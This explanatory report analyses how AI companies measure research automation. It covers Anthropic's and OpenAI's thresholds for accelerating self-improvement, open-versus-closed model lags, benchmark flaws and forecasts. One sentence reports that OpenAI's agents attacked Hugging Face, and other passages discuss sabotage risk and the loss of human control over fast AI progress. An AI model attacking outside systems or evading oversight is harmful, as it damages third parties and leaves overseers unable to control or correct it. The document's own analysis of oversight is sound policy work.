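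Records of how researchers spend their time would show the share spent on each task, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law. They could also show whether time saved on coding goes into new experiments or into reviewing AI's work. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting these records with time-tracking software, though the company would have to deal with privacy concerns. Trials comparing people with and without AI are better at establishing cause, but they are expensive, and their results depend on the choice of tasks and the skill of the participants.

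Some of the easiest figures to collect are hard to interpret. A falling number of researchers would suggest automation, for example, but Anthropic's technical teams kept growing while its agents took on more work. The visible change was in hiring, where iXBT reports that beginners fell from 27% of new technical hires in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. Anthropic was expanding and reorganising at the same time, so even this change may not be due to AI alone. Compute's share of research spending has a similar weakness, because it also rises if a company decides to train larger models.

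Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive ones, such as how companies divide their compute, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and says it published them to encourage disclosure and shared standards. It also thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to update its metrics regularly and has urged other developers to publish similar ones. It wrote that "the public needs more information" while the world considers slowing AI development.

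This is a good argument for publishing imperfect figures, since even a biased measure can reveal a change if the bias stays the same. It holds only if the companies keep their definitions fixed and keep publishing when the results are unwelcome. The argument is weaker for comparing companies, because OpenAI has announced a milestone, while Anthropic has announced a share of work. Both companies drew on Epoch AI's proposal. OpenAI took its categories of research work, and Anthropic took its levels of automation. To produce comparable figures, they would still have to agree on which records to use, how to weight the tasks, and who should do the rating.

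## Safety thresholds defined as a multiple of past speed

OpenAI and Anthropic track research automation partly because their safety policies treat the much faster progress expected from it as dangerous. Most thresholds in these policies concern what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The thresholds for AI research also concern the pace of AI progress, which both companies express as a multiple of its past rate.

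Models could improve faster than people can make them safe. A safeguard that takes six months to build has to work on models six months more advanced than today's. If progress doubles in speed, it has to work on models that would have been a year away at the old pace. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a major acceleration could bring new risks faster than the company's oversight can identify and reduce them, including risks to human control of the AI system. With a speed threshold, a company also doesn't have to predict which dangerous ability will come first, since faster AI research could make all of them arrive sooner.

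### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The upper threshold was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would treat it as crossed if it observed or projected the effective compute of the world's most capable model growing as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

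Anthropic estimated the average year by multiplying 4.2-fold growth in physical compute, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from post-training:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of 35-fold growth give 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Growth compounds, so doubling its pace squares the yearly factor. Growth of 70-fold a year would be only 1.2 times the baseline pace.

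Squaring the baseline also squares any error in it. The threefold gain from post-training was an informal estimate. Without that gain, the baseline falls to about 12-fold and the threshold falls by a factor of nine, to about 140-fold. The detailed definition also did not specify what had to cause the growth, so a large enough spending boom could have met it, even at a rival company.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept the idea of compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, which took effect in April, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant doubling aggregate progress across AI capabilities.

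### Why doubling productivity does not double progress

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an example of doubling the pace of progress. In a baseline year, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

Suppose AI speeds up only the research on algorithms, while compute still triples each year. For overall progress to go twice as fast, algorithms then have to supply a 27-fold gain in one year. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate (3 × 3 × 3), so the research has to go three times as fast.

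Researchers would have to become far more than three times as productive to achieve this. With Ho and Whitfill's spending shares and a constant supply of chips, research effort grows only with the cube root of staff productivity. The table applies that rule to Anthropic's example and assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort.

| Staff productivity | Research effort | Yearly gain in effective compute | Pace relative to baseline |
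|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 12-fold | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 17-fold | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.3 | 37-fold | 1.6 |
| 27 times | 3 | 81-fold | 2 |

The fourfold row matches the median answer in Anthropic's staff poll of March 2026. The 12-fold row matches the average reported in the autumn by users of its most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the threshold had concerned productivity, and Anthropic had accepted its staff's estimates, the company would have crossed the threshold by March. The model behind the table is crude, but the gap between the first and last columns is too large to ignore.

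### Which accelerations count

Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which has to meet several conditions:

- **Pace.** Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate.
- **Baseline.** The doubling has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
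- **Cause.** It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- **Direction.** If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The history of the ECI shows why the conditions on baseline and cause matter. The frontier's pace rose by about 90% after April 2024, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. A threshold at twice the earlier pace would have been 16 points a year, and new training methods and growing budgets might have been enough to exceed it with little help from AI. Under the July 2026 conditions, if AI did not contribute significantly to progress at the time, 15 points a year would count as the fastest past rate and the threshold would rise to 30. Anthropic has to decide when AI's contribution became significant, and if it picks too late a date, the baseline will include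 some of the acceleration it is trying to detect.

Speed alone also doesn't show why progress accelerated. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's pre-training results improved much faster in 2026. The company attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. An observer who saw only the speedup could easily mistake it for the start of self-improvement.

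"Substantial" is a weaker condition than it may sound, because Anthropic can cross the threshold even if part of the doubling comes from sources other than AI. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At the same share, total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to double it.

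Anthropic rewrote the conditions in July to settle another case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to 7.5 points a year without AI tools, but stayed at 15 with them. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided not to count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue unchanged if other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. However, a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without triggering the acceleration condition, even though people might understand much less of the work. Anthropic's separate threshold for heavily used AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage covers some of that risk.

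### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have stronger security controls. A model reaches the upper one, Critical, if it is a superhuman research agent (the leading indicator) or if it causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months (the lagging indicator). OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

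OpenAI's example of four weeks for a step like the one from o1 to o3 implies a baseline of 20 weeks. The actual interval was 14, 17 or 31 weeks, depending on which dates one uses for the two models, and a fifth of that is 2.8, 3.4 or 6.2 weeks. OpenAI could therefore more than double the permitted speed by choosing different dates.

o3 scored 4.4 ECI points higher than o1. A gain of that size every four weeks would add 57 points a year, nearly four times the frontier's recent pace. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would produce six successive generations of models before it met the lagging indicator.

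| | Anthropic, March 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up | Effective compute of the world's best model | Aggregate AI capabilities | Generational improvements |
| Baseline | Average of 2018 to 2024 | Expected and fastest past rates without significant AI help | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Multiple | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Does a forecast count? | Yes | Yes | No |
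| Does AI have to be the cause? | Not in the detailed definition | Plausibly, for a substantial part | Yes |

The difference between a multiple of two and a multiple of five is large because growth compounds. If progress in 2024 matched Anthropic's old baseline of 35-fold a year, six months at five times that pace would multiply effective compute by 35^2.5, or about 7,000. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was about 1,000-fold over a whole year.

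OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### How long a doubling takes to show

An advantage of a higher multiple is that people can detect it sooner. The table shows how many ECI points a frontier would gain after a sudden change from its usual 15 points a year.

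| Time since the change | Usual pace | Double pace | Five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.5 | 18.75 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 12 months | 15 | 30 | 75 |

After three months, a doubled pace has added only 3.75 points more than usual, which is less than the step from o1 to o3. A single good release could produce the same gain without any lasting change in pace. Scores are also uncertain: GPT-4's 90% interval corresponds to a standard error of about 2.7 points. If two models have independent errors of that size, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The extra gain is therefore no larger than that standard error after three months and about twice as large after six.

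Using many models reduces the noise, but Ho and colleagues' simulations still produced frequent false alarms. Progress at five times the past speed would add 15 extra points in three months, nearly four times the standard error, so it would be hard to miss.

Anthropic checks for a doubling by comparing the recent slope of its own version of the ECI with the earlier slope, and then examining the cause of any change. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is so uncertain that the actual pace could be well below the threshold or far above it.

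Anthropic's August risk report is an even closer case. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. With a baseline of 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, which is too small to measure. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

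### Crossing a threshold by forecast

By the time a trend in benchmark scores has doubled, the research behind it is months old. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before. Anthropic's policy partly solves the problem of delay by allowing the company to act on a forecast.

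On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerns a particular model and the later one concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

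Acting on a forecast gives a company more time, but outsiders cannot easily check the company's judgement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its investigation but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic has promised an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It is unclear whether this promise applies yet, because Anthropic has not identified a particular model as past the threshold.

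Crossing the threshold does not commit Anthropic to a pause, either. The company has committed to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It is considering changes to the policy to keep people in control of that work.

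### A fixed limit instead of a multiple

OpenAI's lagging indicator does not account for forecasts, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it would trigger too late. The essay estimates that OpenAI could make about three years' worth of progress before it had to stop. At five times the past speed, the figure should be 2.5 years if "several months" means six months, and only 1.25 years if it means three.

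Both calculations assume that the pace jumps straight from normal to five times normal. If it rose steadily over a year instead, it would average three times normal, and OpenAI would make three years of progress before the six-month period began. The total would be 5.5 years, so the essay's figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The leading indicator could trigger earlier, but a superhuman research agent is also a very late warning.

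The essay objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or specified how long "several months" is. These gaps make the threshold hard to measure, and they matter more because OpenAI itself decides whether the threshold has been met. Self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside organisation evaluated.

The essay goes too far, however, in suggesting that a fivefold acceleration might be within the error of existing measurements. It cites an estimate of algorithmic progress that is uncertain by a factor of about three, but much of that uncertainty is about the rate of progress rather than changes in the rate. If a method overestimates the rate by 50% in both 2024 and 2026, the error cancels in the ratio of the two estimates.

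As a remedy, the essay proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. It estimates that this would leave roughly two years to prepare if the horizon doubles every three and a half months. That seems too long. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, which is less than five doublings, or 17 months, from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours. Two years would be right if two months meant 1,460 hours, but that counts every hour of the day, and METR measures horizons in working time.

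A fixed limit has advantages over a multiple of past speed. An evaluator can check it with one measurement made from outside the company, and doesn't need a baseline or a theory of what caused the progress. A company that crosses the limit also cannot excuse itself by arguing that the cause was hiring.

The measurement would still be difficult. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 already covered 13 months of progress at the essay's doubling time, and testing for a 350-hour horizon would require much longer tasks. The two-month limit is also somewhat arbitrary. It is based on roughly how long a good researcher might need to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. But a model with a shorter horizon could greatly speed up research, and a model could pass the limit on tidy benchmark tasks while remaining poor at real research.

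A fixed limit also ignores how quickly a company reached it. A developer that gets there in three months has had much less time to study the intermediate models than one that takes two years. Both companies' thresholds address this danger, which is a good reason to keep a multiple as well. But a fixed limit is more useful as the earlier warning because it does not require months of evidence about a change in speed. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added tracked capability levels in certain domains.

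OpenAI has also begun to argue for fixed limits. In November 2026, its chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* then called for successive capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one, and OpenAI wants the first to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

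The hard part is deciding where to put the limit. GPT-4's log perplexity on OpenAI's main test set was about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI found transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand that they would appear at that level. He expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

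## Comparing progress between companies and between periods

Anthropic's commitment to delay development depends partly on whether it has a clear lead over its competitors. People usually express such a lead in months, but "six months behind" can mean two different lengths of time, and neither is the same as a difference in capability.

### Gaps, lags and catch-up times

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two rival AI programmes and distinguishes three quantities. The capability gap is the difference between their levels at a given moment, in points on some scale. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped.

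In Gan's model, a follower that has been keeping pace needs twelve months to cover the ground that the leader covered in six, if the leader stops. The follower's progress has two sources. Its own research continues whether or not anyone is ahead. The rest is diffusion, meaning knowledge that the leader developed and the follower picks up. Diffusion is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the follower approaches the stopped leader and has less left to learn from it.

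Suppose both developers gain 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month, and the follower is six months behind. The gap is 7.5 points. If 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, it gains 1 point a month that way and 0.25 from its own research. After the leader stops, the gap falls to 4.4 points in three months, 2.3 in six and 0.9 in nine, and closes after just over twelve. For constant research speeds, Gan's formula is

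catch-up time ÷ calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's gain from diffusion divided by its gain from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 4 and the ratio is 2. Without diffusion, the two times would be equal.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion they imply. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lag were four months, and 58% if it were eight. Gan does not measure the real share, so someone who knows only that a company is six months behind cannot tell whether its rival could stop for six months or for a year without losing the lead.

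The follower's resources also matter. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, so a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months.

The three quantities can move in different directions. The table shows what happens in the model if both developers stop improving their AI models for a year but keep installing chips.

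| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Starting gap | Unchanged |
| Calendar lag | 6 months | 18 months |
| Catch-up time | 12 months | 8.6 months |

Neither developer has gained on the other. But the leader passed the follower's level 18 months ago rather than six, and with more chips the follower could now close the gap faster. The lead would therefore appear to have tripled if measured by calendar lag, but to have shrunk by more than a quarter if measured by catch-up time.

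### From points to months

Outsiders can estimate a calendar lag from public scores and release dates. The usual conversion is

lag in months = 12 × capability gap ÷ frontier's gain per year

A gap of 5 ECI points equals 4 months of progress at the recent pace of 15 points a year, but 7.6 months at the pace before April 2024, which was about 7.9 points a year. A company that stayed 5 points behind the leader throughout would therefore seem to have almost halved its lag in months. If it had instead stayed 4 months behind, the gap would have grown from 2.6 points to 5.

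The frontier moves in jumps, but the conversion assumes that it moves smoothly. When the leader releases a much better model, the capability gap widens that day, while the calendar lag grows by only one day per day. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put its lag at 3.4 months, the time since GPT-5.4 had reached that score. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4-month lag cannot be used to tell how long an open model will take to reach that score.

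Long pauses between records also make a company's lag in time depend on how it is counted. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days. A rival that matched its score on the last of those days would have been level with the frontier in points. By yaroslavvb's rule, which counts from the first date any proprietary model reached the follower's level, the rival would have been almost a year behind. Epoch AI counts from the last date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead, so by its rule the lag would have been zero.

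Reporting the gap itself avoids these problems, but only if readers understand the units. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best American model led the best Chinese one in March by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The report concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". The percentage means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing any votes. Under the usual formula for these ratings, a model with a 39-point lead would win about 56% of the votes against the other. That is a small lead, but it measures voters' preferences, not, for instance, who can automate research sooner.

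### Estimates for open-weight models

Many published lags are between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which users can access only through the developer.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which that model could plausibly have matched the closed frontier. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index, and counted a match as plausible if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

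This rule is lenient because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 15 points a year, 8 points is 6.4 months of progress, which is much closer to the six-month lag than to the headline figure.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on cybersecurity alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months behind closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also tested them on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each result, AISI looked for closed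 models that had done about as well and counted the months between releases.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. DeepSeek's lag on that test must therefore have been longer than the headline range. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell from them whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skills for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

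The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a wider set of benchmarks. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In a separate assessment, it found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. There are now four estimates for GLM-5.2.

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index, by yaroslavvb's rule | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
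| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The longest of the four lags is twice the shortest, although all four describe the same model. So the choice of test matters as much as the April 2024 change in pace.

The comparison also depends on whether a test limits tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, or spending. AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of a long attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A test that allowed $85 per model would give DeepSeek about 70 runs, and its best result might show a considerably smaller lag.

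It is hard to tell whether open models are catching up. AISI had found that open models released from January to September 2025 lagged by six to ten months in cyber capability, so by its tests the lag has narrowed. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag on the ECI was three months and about 7 points, slightly less than its 2026 figures. AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a cyber index in October. That is at the upper end of AISI's newer range, but the two organisations used different tests, so it isn't evidence that the lag has grown again.

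### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates compare public models. If both developers finish models some time before releasing them,

public lag = lag between finished models + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

If an open-weight developer releases its models immediately while the leader waits three months, a four-month lag between their public releases means a seven-month lag in development. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low, since closed developers do not always release their best models. Its other reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

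The correction could be small or large, because OpenAI's release delays have ranged from perhaps one month to about seven, and some models never reach the public.

When two companies are both closed, it is uncertain even which one is ahead. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the study's original scale. At 0.55 units a year, that is about 4.4 months of progress. A company with the better unreleased model could look like the follower if it delays releases a few months longer than its competitor.

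### When the test changes

Comparing two periods requires a test that stays the same, and AI tests rarely do for long. In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark, was about 5% of 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced these problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set that September.

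The scores of 5% and 97.6% are not directly comparable because the problem set was corrected between the two measurements, but the correction cannot explain the whole rise. Suppose errors were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, and the 2025 model solved every faulty problem but had its answers marked wrong. Its true score would still have been below 50%, so at least half of the rise would be real. Epoch AI could resolve the uncertainty by running the 2025 model on the corrected set.

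Some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had such tests. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that always wrote correct code might still score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores without a gain in ability. Because one flaw lowers scores and the other raises them, ability could change while scores stay the same.

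A review cited by Stanford HAI examined nine widely used benchmarks and found that between 2% and 42% of the questions in each were invalid. The way scores are presented can also mislead. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, but its chart shows results as a percentage of human performance. Stanford HAI lists raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models of late 2025.

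Equal improvements also produce smaller gains in score as models approach the top of a benchmark. Under the ECI formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain in capability takes a model from 50% to 73%. The same gain takes a model from 97.6% to only 99.1%, so progress would seem to have almost stopped if judged by raw scores.

The same model can get different scores on the same test, even on the same day, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

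The foundation had given Claude Opus 5 a score of 30% in July. Over the next six weeks, the top score rose by 33 or 70 percentage points, depending on the harness. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between models. The result from the other harness is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's full product could achieve, but it is comparable with rivals' results only if they can also use their own best software.

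### A year of progress in two eras

Anthropic's first speed threshold used an average year between early 2018 and early 2024 as its unit. That period preceded the shift in the main source of gains from larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning and longer computation. Whether a year before that shift is equivalent to a year after it depends on what the year is supposed to measure.

If progress means gains in benchmark capability, the later years contain more of it. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have raised the ECI record more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models did. An ECI point has a consistent meaning in one narrow sense, because it always represents the same change in the odds of success on a benchmark with a given slope. But developers and researchers keep adding new benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Ho and colleagues think the benchmarks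 they used probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. Reinforcement learning works especially well in these areas because a computer can often check the answers. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their method. An index with many mathematics tests could therefore exaggerate how much faster general capability has grown.

Some evidence suggests that the recent gains are broader than that. Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly, and scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The task is very different from a mathematics exam, but this is only one small test, and there is no comparable series from the earlier era to show whether improvement in this kind of reasoning has sped up.

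The two eras differ if development is measured in years. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Someone who measured progress by pre-training compute would record none between the two models. Longer computation also complicates the comparison, because the user pays for it with every answer.

A single series across periods is reasonable for describing how quickly scores have risen, but it is a poor basis for judging how much a given amount of research or compute now achieves. A fairer comparison would use the same tests and the same spending per answer for old and new models, and would separate results for tasks that a computer can mark from results for tasks that need human judgement.

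### What a shared reporting standard would fix

Figures on research automation are even harder to compare than benchmark scores, because each company chooses its own definitions. Suppose a team's AI system writes 1,000 lines of code, of which 400 pass review and enter the codebase. The team's engineers add another 100 lines to it, and ordinary software generates 100 more. AI wrote 91% of all the lines that people and AI produced, 80% of those that entered the codebase, and 67% of the codebase's new lines if automatically generated ones are counted. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is for merged code and counts generated files as code not written by AI. Google's 75% is for "new code", which could mean any of the three.

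The share of work that is "AI-led" depends just as much on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads eight one-hour tasks and people lead two 16-hour tasks, AI leads 80% of the tasks but only 20% of the hours. It is also impossible to convert Anthropic's share of Claude-led work into OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays.

A common standard would have to settle these definitions and specify how much human correction is allowed. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties design the staff surveys, which would let different companies ask the same questions. They also recommend that companies measure automation separately for safety and capabilities research. Two companies could report the same overall share of automated research even though AI was mainly speeding up work on safeguards at one and on more powerful models at the other.

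A report of capability scores would need to give the benchmark version, the harness, the spending limit, and the dates on which the developer finished and released the model. Completion dates and scores for unreleased models are commercially sensitive, so developers might have to give them to a regulator or auditor in confidence. Whenever a benchmark changes, the evaluator should run several older models on both versions, as METR did when it expanded its task suite.

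Fixed definitions also become less useful over time. The share of code written by AI cannot exceed 100%, so as companies approach that limit, the figure will no longer show differences between them, as with a saturated benchmark. Under a standard, a replacement would need to be introduced while the old measure still works, and companies would need to report both for long enough to connect the two series.

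## How the choice of measure changes forecasts

Forecasters can use either measure to predict when AI will reach a milestone. They can extend a trend in capability against release dates until it reaches the milestone, or they can estimate how much development the milestone needs and how fast that development will happen.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a simple example of extending a trend. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. A month of full-time work, about 166 hours, is 8 doublings away from 39 minutes, so on that trend AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. At METR's later rate of one doubling every 131 days, it would get there in 2.9 years.

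This calculation assumes that whatever produced the past trend will continue. METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and automated research to speed it up, but neither effect appears in the arithmetic. To include them, a forecaster has to use the other method:

time to milestone = development needed ÷ development per year

### Three tenfold steps

Suppose a milestone needs three more tenfold increases in effective compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple its efficiency each year, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. That is log₁₀ 15, or about 1.176, tenfold increases a year, so reaching the milestone takes about 2.6 years.

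The table changes one or both of these growth rates. Halving the pace of compute growth means taking the square root of 5, and doubling the pace of efficiency gains means squaring 3.

| Case | Compute growth in a year | Efficiency gain in a year | Tenfold steps a year | Years to milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.176 | 2.6 |
| Compute growth halves | 2.2-fold | 3-fold | 0.827 | 3.6 |
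| AI doubles efficiency progress | 5-fold | 9-fold | 1.653 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2.2-fold | 9-fold | 1.304 | 2.3 |

When AI doubles the pace of efficiency progress, effective compute grows only 1.4 times as fast (1.653 ÷ 1.176), because the supply of chips has not sped up. The progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress is with AI help than without it, is therefore ambiguous unless a forecaster specifies the kind of progress. In this example, it is 2 for efficiency progress and 1.4 for effective compute.

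If both changes happen at once, the pace rises by only about 11%. Someone looking at a chart of release dates would conclude that little had changed, and would not expect the pace to rise sharply if chip supply later recovered.

### If compute grows more slowly

The slow-compute case assumes that efficiency still triples every year. That may be too optimistic, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this dependence. In its model, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Halving the growth rate of all compute then halves that of efficiency, so time horizons also grow half as fast. In the example above, the milestone would take 5.1 years instead of 3.6.

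OpenAI's projections of its compute spending imply that compute will grow at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slow. When the model uses these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it takes place after compute growth slows.

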